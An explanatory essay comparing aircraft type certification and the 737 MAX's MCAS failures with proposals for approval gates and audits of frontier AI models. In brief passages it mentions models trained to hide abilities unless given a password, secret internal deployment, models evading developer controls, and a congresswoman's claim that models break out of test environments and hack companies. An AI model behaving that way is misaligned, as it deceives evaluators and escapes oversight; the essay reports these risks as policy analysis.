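# Where aircraft type certification stops being a guide to AI developers' assessment of their own models

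## How aircraft are certified, how the 737 MAX passed, and how AI developers assess their models

Type certification is the process by which an aviation regulator approves an aircraft's design. In the United States the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and a new model of airliner cannot enter passenger service there without its approval. The type certificate covers only the design, so each aircraft built to that design needs its own certificate. The manufacturer does most of the testing and analysis for a type certificate, and some of its employees approve parts of that work on the FAA's behalf.

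Few people outside the industry paid attention to this arrangement until two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both aircraft, flight control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving it false readings. The FAA had approved the design in March 2017.

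The 737 MAX has become the standard warning against letting a manufacturer certify its own product. Critics now apply that warning to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. These companies set their own risk thresholds, run their own tests and decide for themselves whether to release a model. In June 2026 the head of Anthropic, a leading developer, asked for AI rules modelled on the FAA's, and bills in Congress would require approval before release. Aviation's usefulness as a guide depends on how far AI meets the conditions that make certification work: written standards, a product that does not change after testing, outsiders who can test the product and refuse to approve it, and harms that investigators can count.

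### From application to type certificate

Certification starts when a manufacturer applies to the FAA. Under section 21.17 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a new design generally has to meet the airworthiness rules in force on the date of the application, so the requirements do not change while engineers develop the aircraft. An application for an airliner normally lapses after five years, which prevents a slow project from relying on old rules indefinitely. Most of the rules for airliners are in Part 25 of the same title. They range from how the aircraft must behave near a stall to how it must warn the crew.

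An aircraft design's certification basis is the list of rules it must meet. The FAA and the manufacturer settle this list early in the project, after much negotiation, and record their positions in documents called issue papers. The FAA cannot grant the certificate until every issue paper is closed, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). (The FAA convened this review after the second crash, with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, and a former chairman of the US accident investigation board led it.) The 737 MAX had 88 issue papers, none of which dealt specifically with MCAS.

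When a design has a feature that the FAA did not foresee when it wrote the rules, the agency writes a special condition under section 21.16. This is a new rule for that one design, meant to give the same level of safety as the existing rules. The FAA did this in 2007 for the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787. Special conditions matter for the comparison with AI because they are aviation's ordinary way of dealing with novelty, but they only work if somebody at the FAA notices that a feature is novel.

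The two sides also agree on the means of compliance, the test, analysis or inspection by which the manufacturer will show that it meets each rule. The FAA publishes acceptable methods in advisory circulars, and a manufacturer may propose others. For systems that are critical to safe flight, the usual method is a safety assessment, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigation board, described in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Engineers list the ways in which a function can fail and classify each failure by its effect as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A catastrophic failure is one that the FAA would expect to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be and the more protection the engineers have to build in.

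The applicant shows compliance and the FAA finds compliance, which are two distinct legal acts. Even if Boeing's engineers are certain that a system meets a rule, someone with the FAA's authority must examine the evidence and agree. The FAA also flies the aircraft. It issues the type certificate when it has found compliance with every item on the certification basis and knows of no feature that makes the design unsafe.

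Oversight continues after the aircraft enters service. The FAA can issue airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to inspect or change a part or revise a procedure, and it can ground a whole fleet. It did both with the 737 MAX.

### Who makes the finding

Most aviation authorities delegate some of the work of determining compliance to people in the industry, who have expertise that the authority lacks. US law lets the FAA delegate specified tasks to qualified private persons and withdraw that authority. Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, a company such as Boeing manages a unit of employees who act for the FAA. Boeing pays them, but while they exercise the delegated authority they are supposed to serve the FAA and the flying public.

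Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people at the time of the international review. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing programme. At the start of the 737 MAX project, the FAA delegated the acceptance of roughly 40 percent of the certification plans, which set out how Boeing will show compliance in each area. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91 plans, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation.

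Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that even such extensive delegation could be safe if the FAA stayed engaged, but that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. They also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, whose office audits the FAA, had found evidence of such pressure at Boeing during the same years, but none that related directly to work on the new aircraft. So there is good evidence that saying no was difficult at Boeing, but much less evidence that pressure decided any particular question about MCAS. A later audit by the Inspector General found that the structure of Boeing's programme did not ensure that the delegated staff were independent enough, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees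 Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

### How MCAS passed

In June 2012, Boeing applied to amend the type certificate of the 737, a design the FAA had first approved in 1967, rather than apply for a new one. The review of an amendment focuses on what has changed and what the change affects. The sensors that measure angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, were the same as on the previous generation of 737, so they fell outside that scrutiny even though new software depended on them.

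Boeing added the MCAS software because the MAX's larger engines, in redesigned housings, tended to pitch the nose up in preliminary tests when the angle of attack was already high. Too high an angle of attack leads to a stall. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail. It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

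On the 737 MAX, MCAS read only one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two, one on each side of the nose. Boeing had built MCAS differently for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, where it used at least two sensors, could move the stabilizer only once per activation, and could be overridden by the pilot pulling back on the stick. Boeing's engineers nonetheless did not regard MCAS on the airliner as "new or novel", partly because it was already flying on the tanker, and this helped the airliner's version pass certification.

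#### The change of March 2016

MCAS could originally act only at high speed and in manoeuvres that airliners rarely perform, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, a year before certification, the programme's leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees per activation, about four times the original limit.

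Boeing did not update its system safety analysis to match. The analysis covered the MCAS requirements only through Revision C, which contained only the high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that extending MCAS to low speed therefore required no new analysis.

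After the redesign, pilots went back into a motion simulator and concluded that the hazard category should stay the same, as the NTSB recorded in a footnote. However, this check did not change the written analysis, and it relied on the same assumptions as the original category.

#### The hazard category and the four seconds

Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which in its use meant a remote chance of a failure that might reduce control of the aircraft, reduce redundancy or add to the crew's workload. It rated the failure "hazardous", one step more severe, for the wider range of speeds and manoeuvres that airliners seldom enter, and met the stricter reliability target partly by factoring in how rarely an aircraft would be in that range. The members of the international review did not think the FAA's guidance had been written for this use.

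Neither rating led Boeing to require a second sensor. A rating of "catastrophic" would have ruled out relying on one sensor, because a basic principle of FAA guidance is that the failure of one component must not cause a catastrophe. The choice of category therefore mattered a great deal, and it depended on what pilots would do.

Boeing assumed that a crew would recognise an unwanted activation from the movement of the trim wheel, the pull on the control column or the change in flight path. It assumed they would treat it as a runaway stabilizer, a malfunction for which pilots memorise a procedure, and react within about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would travel a little over one degree, which a pilot could overcome. The full 2.5 degrees took a little more than nine seconds, so a crew that took ten seconds to respond would face the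 full movement.

The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test flights, which allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review looked for studies behind those numbers and found none. The three seconds go back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots, unlike airline crews, also know in advance which malfunction is coming and how to respond. A NASA study had found much longer times among working airline pilots, even for events they expected.

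In a November 2012 email, a Boeing engineer described two simulator sessions on a runaway stabilizer, the failure that MCAS might cause. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, responded in about four seconds. The other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether Boeing should classify the failure as catastrophic, on the assumption that not all pilots would recognise it quickly enough, but Boeing did not. Between 2015 and 2018 Boeing repeated the result in six versions of an internal document, with almost the same wording even after MCAS was redesigned. At least four of the employees who held delegated FAA authority prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that any of these employees told the FAA. No specific rule required them to. The chief project engineer, who had approved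 MCAS, told the committee's staff that he had not known about the test, or that MCAS used one sensor and could activate repeatedly.

In the simulator tests behind the hazard category, Boeing also made the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it without simulating a cause. In flight, a false reading from an angle-of-attack sensor would also make the control column shake to warn of a stall and bring up messages that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the aircraft differ. The tests left these out, so the pilots did not have to pick out a runaway stabilizer from among other alarms. The NTSB considered this the main defect in the assessment. It asked the FAA to make Boeing consider all the alerts that might accompany such a failure, and to have other manufacturers do the same.

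Some engineers did ask about the sensor. An engineer who also held delegated FAA authority wrote "Are we vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures" in December 2015. In June 2016, after a test pilot had found MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft, a colleague asked what would happen if the reading was faulty and was told, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down at once. Participants in a meeting a week later noted that a false reading could activate MCAS but concluded that no redesign was needed. In a December 2018 presentation, Boeing told the FAA that its engineers and pilots had discussed repeated activations during development and judged them no worse than a single one. Boeing also acknowledged that the formal certification records did not contain this reasoning.

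#### What the FAA knew

Boeing later told the House committee that it had informed the FAA many times that MCAS could now act at low speed, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version work in flight tests. This is at least partly true, since the Inspector General's investigators found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change. But the certification engineers and the officials who approve the level of pilot training told the investigators that they did not know, Courthouse News reported. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing failed to submit certification documents on the change, including the large increase in the system's power to lower the nose.

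In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to use the name MCAS inside the company but to present the system to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing function of the 737. They wrote in their notes that stressing that it was new might bring "greater certification and training impact". They checked the plan with a colleague who had delegated FAA authority, and the colleague agreed. According to the certification timeline by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2020), FAA engineers had heard MCAS described as a modification that would activate only under limited conditions, so they did not review it in detail.

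The FAA had at first reserved approval of the most relevant documents. It reserved approval of the stabilizer safety analysis in April 2015, but in December 2016 it accepted the version Boeing had submitted the month before and handed approval to Boeing's delegated unit. It kept approval of the flight control computer's safety analysis until January 2017, when it rejected the current version because of needed corrections and delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

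Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, because the system used the stabilizer in a way the rules had never accounted for. The issue paper would probably have revealed the danger that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column. The members made this judgement in hindsight, knowing about the crashes, but it fits how certification handles novelty. The process could have caught the fault at this point, because the FAA's engineers had the power to ask for more, but they did not know enough about MCAS to see that they should.

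#### The pilot manual

Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost the airlines money. A new system in the manual threatened that aim. On the morning of March 30, 2016, the leaders of the programme approved the more powerful version of MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed an FAA official to ask whether the company could remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. The official, who knew nothing of the redesign, agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the technical pilot knew of the redesign.

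Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress in October 2019 that the company had wanted to give pilots the information they needed to fly rather than details of the system. The committee's staff contrasted this with the 2013 notes, which showed concern about cost and training, but conceded that it was difficult to tell deliberate deception from poor judgement. Most MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed, yet the aircraft's safety case relied on them to counter an MCAS failure in four seconds.

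### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor that a mechanic had just fitted on the left side. The sensor read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew, with help from a third pilot riding in the cockpit, used two cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moves the stabilizer. They turned the trim wheel by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain reported several warnings to maintenance but did not mention the stabilizer or the switches.

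The next morning the same aircraft left Jakarta as flight 610 with a different crew. The control column started to shake at take-off, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the pilots trimmed it back up. This happened more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The pilots countered nearly every push, but not all of the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

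Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive while the aircraft remained in service. The directive described what a false angle-of-attack reading might do and instructed pilots to follow the runaway stabilizer procedure.

On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, and within moments the left sensor was reading 59 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain countered part of that push and all of a second one, but the aircraft was still out of trim when the crew turned off the stabilizer motor, as the procedure required. They had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact the motor was running again, which suggests that the crew had switched it back on. They briefly trimmed the nose up twice. Five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again, and the aircraft dived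 into the ground. All 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, after every other aviation authority had done so.

In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would face one clear malfunction, but both crews faced several at once. The Ethiopian crew found the right switches and still crashed. Lion Air's maintenance and the crews' actions also contributed to the crashes, and investigators examined them at length. But the NTSB said that a well-designed aircraft limits the consequences of human error, whoever makes it.

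The FAA and Boeing mostly followed the certification process, which makes the case awkward for both supporters and critics of certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that they had kept to the rules when they settled the certification basis. An internal FAA review after the first crash, which the agency never finalised, identified gaps in what Boeing had handed over but no "noncompliances". The Department of Transportation OIG (2021) similarly found that the two parties had followed established processes, and that limits in the FAA's guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, as quoted in AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. The House committee's staff argued that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed" because a compliant aircraft had crashed twice. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's international reviewers concluded more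 narrowly that as systems grow more complex, compliance with every rule no longer guarantees safety. They still wanted certification, but with more attention to the whole aircraft and less to individual rules.

### How AI developers assess their own models

A developer of frontier models follows a process a little like certification. The company first writes and publishes its own policy, called a safety framework. The framework lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and sets thresholds at which the company must have particular safeguards in place. Before a release, staff test the model against the thresholds, sometimes with help from outside evaluators. The company publishes the results in a system card, a technical document that accompanies the model, or in a risk report, where it argues how much danger remains with the safeguards in place. Its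 leadership then decides whether to release the model.

Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it several times since. One of its thresholds concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No single test can establish whether a model has crossed this threshold, so Anthropic's staff have had to judge from the combined results of question sets, long tasks that imitate steps in making a weapon, weeks of probing by experts, and trials that compare how far novices get with and without the model.

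Anthropic made such a judgement when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its tests did not establish that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but, unlike with earlier models, its staff could not rule that out. As a precaution, the company released the model with the stricter safeguards, including filters to block dangerous answers and tighter security around the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. In certification terms, Anthropic wrote the standard, chose the means of compliance, made the showing and made the finding. Boeing, even when the FAA delegated the most to it, was applying rules that the FAA had written, under an authority that the FAA could take back.

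## The case for an aviation-style approval gate for AI models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to be able to overrule such decisions, including his own company's. In a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that the United States should model AI regulation on agencies like the FAA. Others who share this view want an AI equivalent of the type certificate, a gate that a product cannot pass until a regulator accepts the evidence that it is safe.

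### Why Amodei moved beyond transparency

Anthropic had previously lobbied for less. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company already thought future models might help people make biological weapons, or might misbehave on their own in ways that threatened humanity. But nobody knew what form these dangers would take or how to test for them, so a law written then could have created a lot of pointless work while missing the worst risks. Amodei had seen this happen with Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy. If a company sets a rigid list of requirements for future models, he says, those that turn out to matter little can easily take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while the list leaves out some of the biggest risks. Such mistakes are harder to correct in a statute than in a company's own policy, because Congress cannot easily revise a law.

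Anthropic supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. It helped pass them in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei hoped the resulting information would later let legislators write narrower and better rules.

He changed his position after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, convinced him that frontier models were a real threat to cybersecurity, including that of banks and critical infrastructure. "It is time to go beyond transparency," he wrote. He still thinks legislators should not write detailed rules for a danger nobody can describe, but he believes they can now describe this one. His evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. For biological weapons and loss of control, he relies mostly on a forecast that these risks may arrive soon, so a sceptic could still use his earlier argument against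 regulating them now.

Amodei compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy depends on but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. It could use this power only for the four risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Companies would also have to protect their models' weights from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

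Amodei leaves open whether the tester would be a government agency, as in aviation, or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

Amodei also says the comparison may stop holding at some point, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems come to look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", a threat to humanity as a whole. Severe biological risks might be especially hard to manage, because attackers would have a strong advantage over defenders. Governments might then need more aggressive measures than an approval gate, but Amodei does not want to write those rules yet, for the same reason that he did not want binding rules in 2024.

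Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei criticises approval agencies for being slow. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, and he fears that a flood of drugs discovered with AI will overload the system. He says he worries more about delay in regulating AI's applications, and more about missed risks in regulating AI itself. But an AI regulator could also face a flood of submissions, and the essay includes no estimate of how long a review should take.

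### Anthropic's draft bill

The essay does not define an unacceptable risk. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside it, and by October it was showing members of Congress a draft bill, which Politico obtained. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals the company had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

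The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine companies and their models. The companies could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

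In aviation, the manufacturer bears the burden of proof, and the FAA can withhold a certificate just because the evidence is incomplete. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show that a disaster was imminent before it could intervene. A regulator with only that power could hardly have stopped the 737 MAX, because the FAA's certification engineers did not know how dangerous MCAS was.

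Shakeel Hashim, who writes for the AI newsletter Transformer, went further in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026). He argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent the release of a dangerous model, and he thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. Whatever the motive, the draft is a much weaker gate than the comparison with aircraft suggests.

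### A certification process for models

The most complete proposal for a true approval gate is Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the FAA's process to AI step by step and borrows some elements from drug regulation. Salvador, then a Harvard undergraduate, was developing an idea that already had prominent supporters. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had told the Senate that his company supported licensing requirements with risk assessments before deployment.

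Salvador begins with a new liquid medicine that an American company's laboratory checked in 1937 for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. It contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Salvador thinks AI is now where drugs were before that law.

He also cites American commercial aviation's safety record of only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. This is weaker evidence for certification than it looks. The figure excludes both 737 MAX crashes because they involved foreign airlines, and pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contribute to the record.

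His argument about incentives is better. A company that needs approval will do more testing, because a regulator demands more evidence of safety than the company would on its own. It also has reason to be honest, because competitors overtake each frontier model within about a year, so it will soon need approval for another, and regulators can make that harder to get. Salvador suggests that Boeing may have been more willing to evade the rules because it depends less on a steady flow of new approvals. He thinks lawsuits after the fact would not create the same incentives, because negligence is hard to prove when nobody understands the models well, and the damage could be greater than the company could pay.

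His imagined regulator, the Federal AI Administration, would cover only models trained using more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). As far as he knew, no model had yet exceeded that threshold.

| Stage | What happens with an AI model | Counterpart for an aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The developer consults the regulator and reports how much computing power it will use | The manufacturer consults the FAA and applies |
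| Before training | A board of officials and independent experts decides whether to authorise training | The FAA sets up a certification board for large projects |
| Training | The regulator monitors training, and the two sides write the certification basis and a plan of experiments | The two sides agree the certification basis and the means of compliance, partly while the manufacturer builds prototypes |
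| Showing and finding compliance | The developer runs the experiments, and the regulator checks them and repeats a sample | The manufacturer tests the aircraft, and FAA pilots fly it too |
| Approval | The regulator issues a deployment card stating where and how the developer may use the model | The FAA issues a type certificate |
| After release | The developer keeps testing and reports incidents, and the regulator can inspect, fine or withdraw approval | The manufacturer provides instructions for continued airworthiness, and the FAA can ground the fleet |

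The training authorisation is the biggest departure from aviation. Salvador wants the regulator involved before training starts mainly because of theft. A trained model's weights are essentially a single computer file, and anyone who copies it has the model without paying to train it. The developer would therefore have to show that its data centres were secure enough for the model it expected to produce. It would also have to describe the model's design, training data, training schedule and safety measures.

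The application would include forecasts of the model's capabilities at checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. The developer would test the model at each checkpoint and compare the results with the forecasts. If the model did much better than expected, the developer would have to tighten safety and security. In an extreme case, such as a model that matched the world's best models a third of the way through training, the board could order a pause.

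The certification basis would also come later than in aviation. The FAA and a manufacturer can agree on it early because they know roughly what the aircraft will be able to do. Salvador proposes that the regulator and the developer write it during training, as checkpoints show what the model can do. It could include special conditions, as an aircraft's can (the Airbus A380 had 32). For a model that turned out to be able to browse the web by itself, Salvador suggests a special condition requiring it to obey the files that list which pages of a website automated visitors should avoid.

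Salvador wants each requirement to be as specific as possible and to come with a test of whether the model meets it. Aviation's rules set a high standard of specificity. For example, one requires a twin-engine airliner to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent once it is 400 feet above the runway. Salvador admits that early AI requirements would have to be looser, and he does not attempt to list them.

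After training, the developer would run the experiments and use the results to argue that the model met each requirement. The regulator would have full access to the model, including its weights. It would watch some experiments, repeat others without telling the developer in advance which ones, and build a private collection of its own tests. If the model failed a requirement, the developer could change the model or seek approval for a narrower use. Any change to the model would require repeating a large, representative sample of the tests. Repeated tests and independent checks would address the kinds of failures that occurred in the certification of the 737 MAX, as long as the regulator's staff understood what they were testing.

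### The obstacles Salvador concedes

Salvador grades a dozen challenges by difficulty and calls five of them "deep", meaning that approval regulation cannot succeed without much more work on them.

A company could evade an approval gate by getting one model approved and releasing another, or by secretly using an uncertified model internally as soon as training finished. Developers can also train a model to hide its abilities unless someone enters a password, which could deceive a regulator during testing. Salvador recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, because Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests came to light when an employee ignored instructions and told regulators the truth.

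The regulator might also be unable to list every requirement a safe model has to meet, partly because people tend to assume that future harms won't be much worse than those they have already seen. Even with a complete list, the available tests might be too unreliable to show that a model met it. Aviation's rules and tests both draw on decades of experience.

The fourth is the computing threshold, which goes out of date. Developers keep finding more efficient training methods, so a model trained with less computing power than the threshold may eventually be as capable as one above it today. Computing power also gets cheaper, so more companies can afford to cross the threshold. Salvador cites a projection that matching the capabilities of a model at the threshold, which cost more than $150 million to train in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. The regulator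 would need to lower the threshold to catch dangerous models, but raise it to keep its workload manageable. Salvador suggests several thresholds, with more scrutiny at each level.

Finally, approval takes time and money, and he fears that the United States could lose its lead in AI if the delay is too long. He expects reviews to get faster with practice, as drug reviews did. The median review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But 11 months would still be very long in a field where, by his own account, no lead lasts more than a year. He concludes that none of the five obstacles seems insurmountable, although he offers only partial solutions.

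### Two bills that would create a gate

By December 2026, members of Congress had written parts of this idea into proposed legislation. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members published a discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with a third bill, the FRONTIER Act, which contains no binding federal safety standards. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

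The MONITOR Act is closer to type certification, because a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. Private bodies called independent verification organisations would evaluate the models. Amodei would accept private testers, but Salvador argues against them. He doubts that a handful of developers with a few projects a year could support a competitive market of private regulators. He also thinks private regulators would have little reason to share what they learned, and that model weights are too valuable to entrust to them. Schiff's earlier *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) called a different arrangement, placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, one of the most promising suggestions.

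The SAFE AI Act draft would do something similar with government staff. Evaluators embedded in the companies would test models before release or internal use, which would make Salvador's secret internal deployment harder. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, this is a veto rather than a licence like the one the MONITOR Act requires, so if the Secretary did nothing, a model could presumably go ahead under SAFE but not under MONITOR. Hashim nonetheless considers SAFE the strongest of the three bills.

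The draft reaches beyond individual models. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, could make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep to them. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The FAA has no comparable power over how quickly Boeing improves its aircraft. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

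The sponsors released an outline of the bill on November 19. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," said Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from her office. She complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, said more mildly that developers should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems are widely used, and that outsiders should check the work. Her support makes SAFE the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties.

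The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as SAFE became law, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim regards this delay as the bill's biggest problem. Amodei estimates that another year or two of progress at the present rate would probably produce AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", so the full regime might arrive after the systems he most wants it to cover. However, a regulator needs time to hire staff and write standards, and if it began reviewing models before it had any standards, its decisions would rest on its officials' judgement alone.

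Other members of Congress want a strong federal role but have settled fewer of the details. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed federal safety standards with continuous testing by the government and third parties, but she had not decided how to enforce them, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

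### Would a gate protect the leading companies?

When Amodei published his essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Strict rules could favor large companies whatever anyone's motives, because large companies can more easily afford an expensive approval process. They can also lobby the regulator, and research on product approval suggests that companies with many past applications get faster decisions and have to supply less evidence.

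Salvador considers this one of the easier problems to solve. His threshold would cover only the largest projects, and a company that can spend $100 million or more to train a model can probably afford to have it certified. The government could use industry fees to subsidise smaller firms, and give newcomers more help with the process. These measures would reduce the cost of certification but do less about lobbying or the advantage held by companies that have been through the process before.

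Anthropic's draft bill only partly fits the accusation. A company trying to shut out its rivals would want a demanding approval gate, but Hashim criticised the draft for being too weak. The draft could still benefit an established developer by limiting when the government could block its models and exempting it from some state laws.

Salvador's own projection of training costs is a larger problem for his reply. If a model at the 2024 threshold costs $1 million to train by 2028, a fixed threshold will cover many small companies, and certification could cost them more than training. If the regulator raised the threshold to exempt them, it would miss models as capable as those it was set up to examine.

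## The case that the 737 MAX calls for independent auditors

Some people who cite the 737 MAX want outside auditors for AI rather than an FAA. They worry about who checked the aircraft, and they want auditors to have access to a developer's internal records whether or not anyone has to approve a model before release. Auditors can start work without a rulebook as detailed as Part 25, so this position depends less on AI models resembling aircraft. Its difficulty is that Boeing paid the delegated staff who did the checking, and auditors paid by AI developers could have the same conflict of interest.

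### What the auditors would do

The fullest version of the proposal is Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). It has more than 40 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim in it. Some work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could gain business if audits became normal.

They want auditors to verify what a developer says about its safety and security, and to judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Both tasks require confidential information, such as how the company trained a model, how it allocates its computing power and what its staff say in interviews. They think public reports cannot replace this access, because companies have good reasons to keep many of the relevant details secret and outsiders need expertise to interpret them.

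They prefer private auditors to self-assessment because companies in other industries have a poor record of "checking their own homework". They also do not want to rely entirely on governments, which may lack the expertise, staff and speed. The FAA's experience supports this concern, since it had 45 people supervising about 1,500 at Boeing. But private firms would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts, and the authors list expanding the supply of auditors without lowering quality among the most urgent problems.

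The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how its leaders make decisions about safety. The authors argue that testing a model in isolation can mislead, because the danger also depends on the hardware and on how the company is run. MCAS was likewise dangerous partly because of a sensor that fell outside the FAA's scrutiny, and partly because Boeing's staff did not pass on what they knew.

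Two other parts of the proposal address faults that occurred at Boeing. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of just checking the ones the company had selected. Boeing's simulator tests left out the alarms that would accompany a real sensor failure, and an independent tester might have included them. Auditors would also state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true. Under such a rule, Boeing's analysis of MCAS would have lapsed in March 2016, when the programme's leaders approved the more powerful version. The rule works only if the auditor learns of the change, so Brundage and colleagues want some of the monitoring to be automatic and continuous.

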